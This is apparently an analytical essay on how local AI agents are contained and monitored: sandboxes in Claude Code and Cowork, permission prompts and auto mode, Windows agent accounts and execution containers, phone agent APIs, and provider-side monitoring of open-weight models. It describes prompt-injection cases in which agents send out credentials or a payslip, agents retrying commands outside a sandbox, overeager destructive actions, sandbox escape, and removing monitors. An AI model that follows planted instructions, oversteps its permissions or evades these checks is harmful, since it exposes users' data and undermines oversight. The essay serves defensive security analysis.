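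Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both a network layer and a file layer. Without the network layer, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's private keys. Without the file layer, it could tamper with files outside the sandbox to regain network access.

Even within the working folder, the sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings, the shell's startup files, and scripts that git, the version-control program, runs automatically. A command that could edit these files might grant itself new permissions, as in the earlier example of `rules.conf`, or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. A user can't exempt one of these files without turning off the whole file layer.

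The sandbox, though, leaves much of the agent unchecked. It is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow the program's own permission rules instead. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, as do commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. The sandbox is not available on native Windows. On other systems, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user, approval from a second model, or no approval.

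Sandboxed commands can also read most of the disk by default, including files that contain credentials. `summarise.py` could read `bank.csv` or the user's private keys, and only the network layer would prevent it from sending them out. Users can block particular files or have the sandbox replace a secret with a placeholder. The command includes the placeholder in its request, and the proxy substitutes the real secret if the destination is approved. The agent can then use a credential without having it, but only if the user has listed the credential and allowed the proxy to decrypt traffic.

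Administrators can require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid retries outside it. Even with these settings, the file tools and MCP servers remain outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises anyone who wants one boundary around everything to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine, or the sandbox's underlying software. Willison (2026) complained that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for others to judge how far to trust them. Anthropic's documentation is better because a careful reader can find all of these gaps in it.

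### Cowork's local virtual machine

Many users of Claude Cowork can't read shell commands, so Anthropic didn't want the product's safety to depend on their judgement. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, which is the code that sends text to the model, receives its choice of action and carries it out. The agent could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

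No component of Cowork's first version could grant an exception to its isolation. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. Planted instructions or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command unsandboxed. Even if the agent in Cowork gained full control of the guest system, two of the six main isolation mechanisms would remain in place because they were outside the guest's kernel.

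This design came closer to complete mediation than Claude Code's sandbox because everything the agent did to the user's computer had to cross the machine's boundary. The check at that boundary could still apply a bad rule, as the upload to an attacker's Anthropic account showed.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's own system, but left code execution inside. It did this because when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, they tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases.

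Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the result for sessions that still run locally rather than in the cloud. Shell commands and any code Claude writes run in the virtual machine. File reads and writes in connected folders, web fetches and local MCP servers run outside it, where a permission system in the application controls access. If the agent writes a script to read the forty invoices, the virtual machine limits which files the script can reach. If it uses its file tool instead, only the application's own code keeps it away from the rest of the disk. The agent can also keep using its file and web tools when the virtual machine is down.

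Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. This argument is strong for scripts, whose behaviour is the hardest to predict, but weaker for MCP servers, which can do on the agent's behalf whatever their code and the user's permissions allow. Ciliberto and colleagues, who count every process that runs for an agent as part of it, would probably say that part of the agent now runs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators can disable them on managed devices.

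The move also made the application's permission code part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution, because it found that the flaws in its products had appeared in the parts it built itself, while standard components such as hypervisors had held up well.

### Human approval as a check

A permission prompt is a form of mediation in which the program holds a request until a person decides. Three of Anthropic's figures often come up in discussions of how well this works, and they measure different things:

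| Figure | What Anthropic measured | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Share of Claude Code's permission prompts that users approved | How many of the approved actions were harmful |
| 84% | Reduction in prompts when Anthropic's own staff used the sandbox | Whether there was less harm |
| 83% | Share of 52 real overeager actions that an automated approver blocked | How it would do on other kinds of bad action |

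A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 95% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 95% of all requests. To judge reviewers, we need to know how often they refuse the requests they should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate, 97%, and an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, the automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Six of the commands that testers refused got past auto mode, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

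The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing of their own to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product. Even so, the true figure for human review would have to be more than six times the reported one to match auto mode's.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each extra prompt lets a human reviewer check another action but leaves less attention for the rest, so coverage affects accuracy. A rule that a person must approve every action could formally achieve complete mediation and still let most dangerous actions through.

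Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have replaced approval in advance with supervision, which can stop an agent that is going wrong but may come too late to prevent a particular action.

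The sandbox addresses fatigue by reducing the number of prompts. With an 84% reduction, a user who used to get 100 prompts would get 16. The operating system now checks each file and connection that a sandboxed command tries to use, so checking hasn't fallen by the same amount. Users may also be more attentive to the remaining prompts, but Anthropic's figure, which comes from its internal use, doesn't measure attention.

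The 83% figure comes from a small sample. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, or about nine. Even if the sample were random, catching 43 of 52 would be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 91%. But Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

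In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier processes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. This doesn't prevent errors when the user's own words are ambiguous.

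Auto mode also leaves some actions unchecked by design. Tools that only read files skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them through version control. This fits the earlier conclusion about reversible harms, provided the agent can't damage the stored history.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This is consistent with the experiment if the reviewer is an expert checking a few important actions rather than clicking through fifty prompts in an afternoon.

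### Checks that start late or have nothing to detect

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code with a similar cause. At startup, the program read a project's configuration before asking the user whether to trust the folder. The configuration could specify commands to run, so in the simplest case a stranger's project could run code on the user's machine before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the configuration.

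This is the start-up gap that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. The prompt worked as intended, but it appeared only after the system had acted. Designers tend to treat a file on the local disk as the user's own, even though it may have just arrived from the internet. Anthropic advises treating the opening of a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

A different problem arises when the check runs on time but the request looks normal. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee pasted in a researcher's disguised prompt, and Claude sent out credentials. The model's defences relied on judging the user's intent, but the attacker controlled the evidence of that intent.

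Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case. These limits can block the agent's access to the credentials or to the attacker's server. By default, Claude Code's sandbox blocks access to the server but not to the credentials.

Anthropic has since configured auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user requests them. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is an improvement because the rule no longer depends on intent, but the model still has to detect that a command would send out a secret. A network limit can block the connection regardless of its contents.

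### Why isolation shut out the security software

Before adopting Cowork, companies' security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside it. EDR software runs on the host and tracks the processes there. It registers Cowork's virtual machine as one large process, and the programs inside run under a different kernel. If the invoice script ran directly on a Windows laptop, the software could record that Claude had started Python and that Python had opened forty files. If the script ran inside the virtual machine, the software would record neither event, even if the script did something that one of its rules would have blocked.

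The same boundary that stops the agent from reaching the host's processes also stops the host's security software from inspecting the agent's. Anthropic offers administrators event logs that they can retrieve afterwards, but it acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring. In its October 2026 guidance, Anthropic still tells companies to consider the lack of EDR visibility before they deploy Cowork.

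How much a company loses depends on what it used EDR software for. Much of what that software does is protect the rest of the computer, and the virtual machine now does that more reliably. But the agent can still damage the connected folder and misuse any destination it is allowed to contact, and live detection would help most in those places.

Installing a sensor inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, but an agent that gained control of the guest system might be able to disable the sensor or feed it false information. A monitor at the boundary, like the one Hempel and colleagues built, avoids this weakness but doesn't record the processes inside. Moving Cowork's agent loop to the host weakened containment but probably also restored some visibility, because EDR software can in principle observe the file reads and web fetches that now happen there.

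### Agents the organisation doesn't know about

An organisation can't require a sandbox or collect logs for an agent it doesn't know exists. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 82% said their organisation had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, although 68% were highly confident they could see the agents they had.

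These figures are poor evidence about laptops. The survey covered agents of all kinds, including automations inside online services, and respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripts. Token Security, which sells products for managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% is a share of organisations, so a company that found one forgotten script counts as much as a company that found a thousand agents.

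Better data exist on how many people use local agents, though they too come from security vendors and cover only those vendors' customers. Netskope's *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) reports that 75% of organisations used Claude Code and 58% used Codex, both up from negligible levels a year earlier. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found that 55.5% of developers at its customers used AI coding assistants in June 2026. Local agents have clearly become common at work, but neither report shows how much of this use the organisations had approved, and no good estimate exists of how many agents run without the organisation's knowledge.

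Microsoft Defender has a preview feature that finds local agents on Windows devices, lists who uses them, and shows which resources the agents can reach through those users' permissions. It covers a set list of products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, on devices that the organisation has already enrolled. It would probably miss a script that an employee wrote to connect a model to the shell, as well as any agent on a personal laptop that the organisation doesn't manage.

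## Assistants and agent controls built into the operating system

The companies that make operating systems are building AI agents into them. A company may supply an assistant with powers that ordinary programs lack, such as reading whatever is on the screen. This can remove a checkpoint, because the assistant does without permission what other programs would need permission to do. The company may also supply containment that limits the agents on the machine, whoever wrote them, which can create a checkpoint on a laptop that had none.

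### What a privileged assistant adds to the TCB

Under Anderson's exemption clause, a program that isn't subject to the checks becomes part of the security apparatus. How much this matters for a built-in assistant depends on its powers and the policy in question.

An assistant that reads the screen bypasses file permissions. If `bank.csv` is open in a spreadsheet, the assistant can read the balance from the window without permission to open the file. It is therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for any policy about keeping the balance private, especially if it uses a remote model, because it then routinely sends what it reads off the machine. An assistant that can only read is outside the TCB for a policy against deletions, because it can't delete anything.

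Control over other applications is a much larger power. When an assistant clicks "Pay" in a banking app, the app usually can't tell whether a person made the click, and the bank's login check passes because the user's login is valid. Such an assistant is in the TCB for nearly every policy about what happens on the machine, since it can do almost anything the user could do with a mouse and keyboard. Permission to skip consent prompts has a similar effect, but only for the resources those prompts protect.

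Such an assistant would also have to meet Anderson's other two requirements. Its language model fails the requirement that it can be fully analyzed, but a vendor can protect the code from tampering fairly well. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), agents that integrate with Windows must carry a signature from a trusted source, so that Windows can block those that turn out to be malicious. The same document warns of prompt injection through files and app windows. Prompt injection doesn't change the code, so the signature remains valid even though the assistant is now following an attacker's instructions. It is better to keep the assistant out of the TCB by making it pass the same checks as any other program.

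### An assistant as a confused deputy

Passing the same checks isn't always enough. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise unread mail, and a message from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to reply with the user's latest payslip attached. The assistant has permission to read mail, open the Documents folder and send replies. The system checks each step and allows it because the assistant has the necessary permission. It doesn't check the permissions of the stranger, who has no right to the payslip.

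This is the same confused-deputy problem as the compiler that overwrote the billing file. The system needs to know on whose behalf the assistant is acting, so identifying the assistant correctly isn't enough. There may be no clear answer, since the user's request and the stranger's instruction reach the model as one stream of text.

Miller and colleagues instead favoured handing over the authority together with the name. A user who asks the compiler to write to a file would also give it permission for that file, and the compiler would use that permission instead of its own. In the mail example, the request would carry the right to read unread messages and show a summary. The hidden instruction would then fail because the assistant would have no right to open the payslip or send anything.

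The maker of an operating system is well placed to tie an assistant's access to the user's choices, because it supplies the dialogs in which users make them. When a user picks a file in the system's own dialog, the same click can identify the file and grant the assistant access to it. This works well for a request such as "summarise this document", but badly for "sort out my tax return", because neither the user nor the assistant knows at the start which files the job will need. The system then has to grant broad access or keep interrupting the user for permission.

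### A separate account for the agent

Windows has taken the simpler step of no longer treating the agent as the user. Copilot Actions, an assistant that Microsoft previewed in late 2025, clicks, types and scrolls in other apps. If it ran in the user's account, these powers would put it in the TCB for almost everything. Instead, the assistant and the applications it drives run under a separate standard account, so Windows can again enforce the agent's own row in the access matrix. The user shares files with this account much as they would with a family member who uses the same computer.

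The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. This helps with the trusted-path problem that Loscocco and colleagues described, because an agent confined to its own desktop can't easily click "Approve" on the user's. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that separate sessions isolate the clipboard, input devices and interactive desktop, among other things, and that this reduces the risk of imitation windows and injected clicks.

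The controls are less strict than the phrase "separate account" suggests. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn the feature on, and doing so turns it on for every user of the device. At first, an agent could read and write six folders in the user's profile whenever the feature was on: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In builds from December 2025, access requires the user's consent. The user chooses "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent, and the choice applies to all six folders together.

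Suppose the forty invoices and `bank.csv` are both in Documents, and the user's private keys are in a hidden folder elsewhere in the profile. The agent can't reach the keys by default, which is an improvement on running it in the user's own account. But a user who chooses "always" so that the agent can read the invoices also gives it access to the bank records and the family photographs. The agent's account can also use any app installed for all users and any folder open to everyone who signs in.

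Similar compromises affect agent connectors, the MCP servers through which agents use Windows apps and tools. Microsoft puts a proxy in front of registered connectors to handle consent, auditing and containment, and by default they run in an agent session. However, according to Microsoft's preview documentation, the user grants file access to the host app, the program that uses the servers, and every server the host uses then shares that access, so one row of the matrix applies to several sources. Contained servers can also reach the internet. If the user granted file access for one server, a weather server that never requested it could therefore read the invoices and send them out.

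Servers in one common package format can't yet run in the agent session, and a Windows setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors" lets them run outside it with more access. Microsoft offers the setting for testing and warns about the risk, but whether a connector is contained depends on how its developer packaged it and whether the setting is on.

### How Microsoft Execution Containers work

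Agent accounts suit an assistant that works alongside the user for a long time. Microsoft built a lighter option, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), for coding agents that run hundreds of short commands. MXC is a software library that starts a program inside a container, a kind of sandbox, and has the operating system enforce the restrictions. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), states the principle behind this design: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Microsoft previewed MXC in June 2026 and released it for general use on 7 October.

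The announcement gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it should not change that configuration, even if doing so would be the quickest way to finish. Under MXC, any attempt to change it should fail, whatever the model or its tools do.

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces the mechanism through the preview's source code. A developer writes a configuration that names the command to run, the folders it may read or write, its network access, and its use of things like the clipboard. MXC chooses a type of container and translates the rules into whatever that type can enforce. The default on Windows is a process container, which uses AppContainer, a restricted identity that starts with almost no rights. In the version built directly on AppContainer, Windows creates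 the new process suspended, and MXC attaches the remaining restrictions before the first instruction runs. This closes the start-up gap that affected Claude Code's trust prompt. The process also gets a fresh set of environment variables, which is useful because developers often keep passwords and keys in them.

If the agent ran `summarise.py` this way, the configuration could let the script read the invoice folder and write to one output folder, but block its network access. If the script tried to open `bank.csv` elsewhere on the disk, Windows would return an error without relying on the agent's own code. The same restrictions would normally apply to any child process the script started.

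The same configuration can lead to different enforcement on different machines, though. Holmwood found three methods behind the process container. The preferred one passes the whole policy to Windows in a single call. On machines that didn't support that call, a standard build of the preview edited the access lists on the user's real files and had to undo the edits afterwards, with extra code to clean up after a crash. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) advises developers to test the exact version of the operating system and type of container they will use.

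### Stable and experimental containers

In June, Microsoft divided the container types into those that developers could use normally and those that they had to switch on as experimental:

| Type | What separates the agent from the user | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process container (Windows) | Restricted rights for one process | Stable |
| Isolation session (Windows) | A separate account and session | Experimental |
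| Windows Sandbox | A disposable Windows virtual machine | Experimental |
| WSL container (Windows) | A Linux container in a small virtual machine | Experimental |
| Micro-VMs (Windows and Linux) | A very small virtual machine | Experimental |
| Bubblewrap and LXC (Linux) | Isolation features of the Linux kernel | Stable |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The Mac's built-in sandbox | Experimental |

The same page warned that some generated policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", so the "stable" label did not guarantee security. A later version moved Seatbelt to the stable group and kept the warning.

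According to CodeReport Global, process containers in the October release are available on Windows 11, macOS and Linux, while micro-VMs remain experimental. Its description doesn't make clear whether session and WSL containers are available or experimental. Process containers are therefore the most mature type on Windows, but they share a kernel with the user's other programs, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel can leave the container. Microsoft's June post cites research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as the reason for developing micro-VMs.

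Holmwood's reading of the isolation session shows why it deserved the experimental label. When a program shared a folder with the agent's account, Windows also shared everything beneath it, so a careless request could have exposed an entire drive. The developers had added an emergency filter that dropped requests for a list of dangerous folders. It compared the text of each path, and the developers acknowledged in a code comment that it missed some other ways of naming the same folder and that the proper fix belonged in Windows. Developers publish preview code like this partly so that people can find such problems, and this code may well have changed before October.

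When someone reports a vulnerability in Windows, Microsoft asks whether the flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to warrant a prompt fix. A flaw in something that Microsoft treats as neither might wait a long time for a fix. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had built the agent workspace on recognised security boundaries and would defend them under these criteria. A company that plans to rely on process containers should look for an equally plain commitment about them, because general availability alone doesn't provide one.

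### Who writes the policy, and who can avoid it

Developers and IT administrators write MXC's policies, and the operating system enforces them. A home computer has no IT administrator, so in practice the agent's developer decides what the agent may access. The running agent can't grant itself more access, but the policy isn't independent of the company that sells the agent, which can ship a wider policy if a narrow one draws complaints.

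An agent can also run outside MXC, because its developer has to call the library and can choose to contain the model's generated code, the plug-ins, the tools or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a typical coding agent as running in the user's own session, while its tool calls and code "can run inside containers". This division is much like the one in the later version of Claude Cowork, and it has the same weakness, because the agent's main program has the user's rights for anything it does directly.

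An agent whose developer never adopts MXC runs like any other program. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and the open-source agent OpenClaw among those that supported it in October, and Claude Code among those expected to follow. Support in Claude Code would be valuable because its own sandbox doesn't work on native Windows. But adoption is voluntary, and an employee's home-made script won't be among the supporting products.

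Microsoft wrote in June that organisations could use Intune, its device-management service, to require MXC isolation and set rules on files. Millward reports that in October Microsoft promised that Intune policies would "soon" manage the process containers of agents that integrate MXC. These policies will govern only agents that already request a container. To stop other agents, an administrator would need a separate rule about which programs may run.

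An administrator has to know which agents are on a device before controlling them. In May 2026, Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's agents, began discovering local agents on Windows, starting with OpenClaw. Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code would follow. The October announcement still listed Agent 365's control over MXC containers as coming in the near future, along with a feature of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, for distinguishing an agent's activity from its user's. At that point, an administrator could use Agent 365 to find OpenClaw on a laptop but not yet to put it in a container.

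None of this controls what an agent does on a remote service once it is allowed to connect. CodeReport Global notes that a sandbox can block a connection to GitHub but can't decide whether the account the agent uses there should be able to change a particular project.

### Apple and Android

Phones start from the opposite position. Android gives each app its own user ID and iOS confines each app to its own area of storage, so an app can't normally open another app's private files. A desktop agent has the user's reach unless somebody limits it, while a phone agent can do little in other apps until somebody gives it extra powers. There are two main ways to give them, and Windows has a counterpart to each:

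| System | Named actions that apps offer | Control through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Agent connectors, through a registry and proxy | Agent workspace, with its own account and desktop |
| Apple | App Intents | On a Mac, accessibility and screen-recording permissions from the user |
| Android | AppFunctions | An accessibility service that the user turns on |

With App Intents, a developer declares actions such as "send message" and the information each one needs, and Siri or the Shortcuts app can run them. The developer can require the user to unlock the device first, and the action can stop to ask for confirmation. AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16 in 2025, works similarly. The request goes through a system service, and the caller needs a particular permission.

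Rules for these requests are as easy to write as rules for calls at a tool gateway, and the assistant never needs access to the app's files. But the target app carries out each request with its own rights, so it can become a confused deputy unless its developer has considered which requests should need confirmation. The assistant is also limited to the actions developers choose to offer, which is good for security but frustrating for users whose apps offer none.

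Screen control fills that gap but requires broader access. On a Mac, a program with the accessibility permission can operate other apps in general, not just the one the user had in mind. Permission to send scripting commands, an older mechanism, is narrower because it applies to one pair of programs at a time. An Android accessibility service can read other apps' screens and press their buttons, but since Android 14, apps can hide sensitive parts of the screen from services that aren't declared as tools for people with disabilities. iOS gives ordinary apps no general way to operate one another.

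The Windows workspace handles screen control better than the Mac or Android permission does, at least in principle. A Mac or Android user who grants the permission puts the agent on their own screen, alongside everything else that is open. Windows gives the agent a separate screen and account, so the agent can see only the apps it runs there. However, Apple and Google start with apps already separated, while Windows has to protect a large body of older desktop software that assumes one user and one set of rights.

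### The vendor as judge of its own assistant

There is a good case for letting the operating-system vendor run the monitor. Loscocco and colleagues showed that application checks need support from the operating system, which the vendor controls. The vendor can place a check in the kernel, protect it with secure boot and virtualisation-based isolation, and display an approval prompt that other programs can't imitate. Users already have to trust the vendor that wrote their kernel, so this arrangement doesn't require them to trust anyone new, though it does add code. A shared mechanism also saves each agent's developer from building one, and Anthropic's products had failed in the parts it built itself.

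The vendors that build these controls into operating systems also supply assistants. Microsoft has Copilot, Apple has Siri and Google has Gemini. Each company wants its assistant to feel effortless, and every permission prompt or refusal makes it feel less so. A vendor can remove this friction by exempting its own assistant from the controls while still applying them to other companies' products.

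Operating system vendors have a mixed record so far on treating their own agents and other companies' agents alike. Microsoft put Copilot Actions under an agent account, although it could have given it system rights, and GitHub Copilot CLI, also a Microsoft product, adopted process containers early. Microsoft also published MXC's source code, except for the component that creates agent accounts for isolation sessions, which let Holmwood find the weak filter. Android's AppFunctions looks less even-handed, because in Android 16 only privileged, preinstalled apps could hold the permission to call other apps' functions. Apple can sign its own system software with private entitlements that let it skip consent prompts other companies' programs would trigger.

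Restrictions like Android's may really be meant to protect users. Fewer callers mean fewer programs that an attacker can hijack, and a phone's owner might well prefer one assistant with such powers to fifty. The same restrictions favour Google and the phone makers, and we can't tell from the design how much each motive counted. For Anderson's purposes, it matters only whether the assistant passes through the check.

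An administrator could roughly test whether an access rule binds the built-in assistant without the vendor's cooperation. The administrator would deny the assistant access to a folder, put a harmless file in it, and ask what the file contains. If the assistant reports the contents, the rule doesn't bind it. If it can't, the test shows only that one path is checked, and the assistant might still get the same text from the screen, a search index or a stored preview.

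Those other paths will soon matter more. Millward reports that Copilot will draw on local files and recent activity on newer Windows machines, and will organise files, troubleshoot and run workflows with the user's permission. If these features work through an agent account, a folder rule can apply to Copilot as it would to any other agent. If they work through an index that Windows builds with system rights, the index has to apply the rule again each time Copilot queries it, because the file's own permissions no longer block access.

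Microsoft has stated goals that would help to settle such questions, including making every action of an agent distinguishable from the user's and having Windows verify agents' activity with a tamper-evident audit log. Another goal is user approval of all actions, which Copilot Actions doesn't meet, since it "may" ask for approval of sensitive steps. This is probably for the best, given how few dangerous commands people caught when they had to approve everything. The audit log is more important, because an outsider who wants to know whether Copilot obeys the same rules as Codex needs a record of what both of them did, and Microsoft currently both makes Copilot and decides what Windows records.

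## Open-weight models run without a provider

Codex, Claude Code and similar agents normally send a request to a model company's servers before each step, so the company can check what the agent decides even when the agent runs on someone else's laptop. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. When a user runs one on their own hardware, the company no longer receives these requests and can't check the agent's decisions. Someone can still check the agent on the endpoint where it runs.

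### Checks on inference and checks on effects

Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into a model's output. If the invoice agent uses a remote model, it sends the provider the user's request and the text of the invoices, and the provider sends back the next command to run. A check on inference applies to this exchange, while a check on effects applies to the results of running the command, such as a file opening on the laptop or a payment reaching the bank.

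| | Check on inference | Check on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place | Provider's servers | Operating system, network, or the service the agent acts on |
| Information it receives | Prompts and outputs | File operations, connections, requests |
| Possible responses | Refuse, log, suspend the account | Block, hold, log |
| After a switch to a local model | Gone, unless the owner builds a new one | Unchanged |

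With a local model, the provider receives nothing. `summarise.py` still has to request access to every file through the kernel, and kernel hooks, virtual machines and proxies treat those requests the same way wherever the model ran.

Running the model locally can even allow stricter checks on effects. An agent with a remote model needs a connection to its provider, which attackers can abuse, as the attack on Claude Cowork showed. An agent with a local model could total the forty invoices with no network access.

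Many people rent open-weight models from hosting companies, so open weights don't by themselves remove the check on inference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. A host can log and refuse requests just as OpenAI can, but a customer who dislikes its rules can use the same model through another host or run it on their own hardware.

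### What providers have caught

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor requests, ban users, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, and withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it permanently loses these options for that model.

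Providers do use these powers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and propaganda. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account and linked them to a French advertising agency. The operation had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites built a real audience.

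A monitor on the agency's own computers would probably have recorded people writing articles and uploading them to websites, which is normal work for an advertising agency. The prompts were much more revealing because they contained instructions to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Checking inference therefore leaves a narrower semantic gap here than any check on files or connections. A provider can also compare many customers, which a monitor with only one laptop's history cannot do.

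The model's refusals also give the provider some control. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal partly succeeded, since it kept out the most dangerous content but did not stop the operator.

### Limits of the threat reports

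These cases show that monitoring by providers can work, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and a company can't report misuse it never noticed. A separate Anthropic study covered a larger sample of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, but it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

Outside investigators also deserve some of the credit, since Anthropic first identified the operation in the Central African Republic after their tip. In another case, a French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, so the activity was mixed in with that of the real customers. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations, and a ban after that does not help the people whose records were already taken.

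Providers also lose track of an operation when its output leaves their servers. Anthropic says its visibility into influence operations ends once they go live, and it relies on public reporting and data from other companies to find out what happened next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) partly overcomes this limit by drawing on investigations of break-ins as well as use of Google's Gemini models.

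It is even harder to establish what happens after a model refuses a request, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also described wide use of open-weight models on local machines, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

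The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days. The posts that OpenAI found had hardly any readers. The check on inference worked as intended, but the campaign continued. The platforms, which check effects, did real damage to it without needing to know which model had written the posts. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back for help editing the report. If the user had edited it with a local model, OpenAI would have known only about the request it refused.

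This is only one case, but switching between models seems to be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that the people the company banned increasingly appeared to use several models.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who misuse a model on purpose, so we can't use it to estimate how often a provider would notice an agent that deletes the wrong folder for a well-meaning user, or one that pursues aims of its own.

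### Reasons to do without a provider

Many people have lawful reasons to avoid the provider's checkpoint. To check the invoice agent's prompts, a provider has to receive the invoices. A law firm or a hospital may be unable to accept that, and a journalist may not want any company to be able to read a source's documents. A provider can also suspend an honest customer's account by mistake or because it changed its rules.

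AISI focuses on the risks of open-weight models but acknowledges their benefits. An organisation can host one privately, adapt it to particular tasks, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will alter or retire it. Mozilla advocates for open models, but its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives good examples of uses that need no company's permission and that commercial providers might never have served. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A New Zealand broadcaster has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

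Open weights also help with oversight. Some safety research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, requires access to a model's weights, and when those are open, independent researchers can do it without the developer's consent. A company that tests a local model before deployment knows the same model will run the next day, whereas a remote provider could change its model after the tests. An open-weight agent still needs an external check, because researchers can't completely analyse a large model even with access to its weights.

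### Owners who want oversight and owners who don't

Whether that check remains in place depends on the device owner, the person or organisation with administrator rights. For example, a company that runs a local model because its invoices are confidential can still put the agent in a virtual machine, send the agent's traffic through a proxy and keep the policy where the agent can't edit it. Microsoft built its execution containers partly for such cases. Millward lists LM Studio, a program for running models locally, and Unsloth AI, which makes tools for adapting them, among the products that supported the containers in October 2026.

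The company can also rebuild the check on inference by running the model on its own server, requiring every employee's agent to use it, and keeping a log that employees can't alter. It would then have the full prompts without sharing them with an outsider, but it would lack a large provider's investigators and their comparisons across customers. It would also need to restrict which programs may run on its laptops, since an employee could otherwise download a second model and use it unrecorded. The employee can't simply switch off this restriction, because the company owns the laptop.

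An owner who doesn't want oversight can remove the monitor, even if someone has verified its code. A malicious owner controls physical access to the machine, unlike the malicious user Anderson considered, who used a machine that the Air Force guarded.

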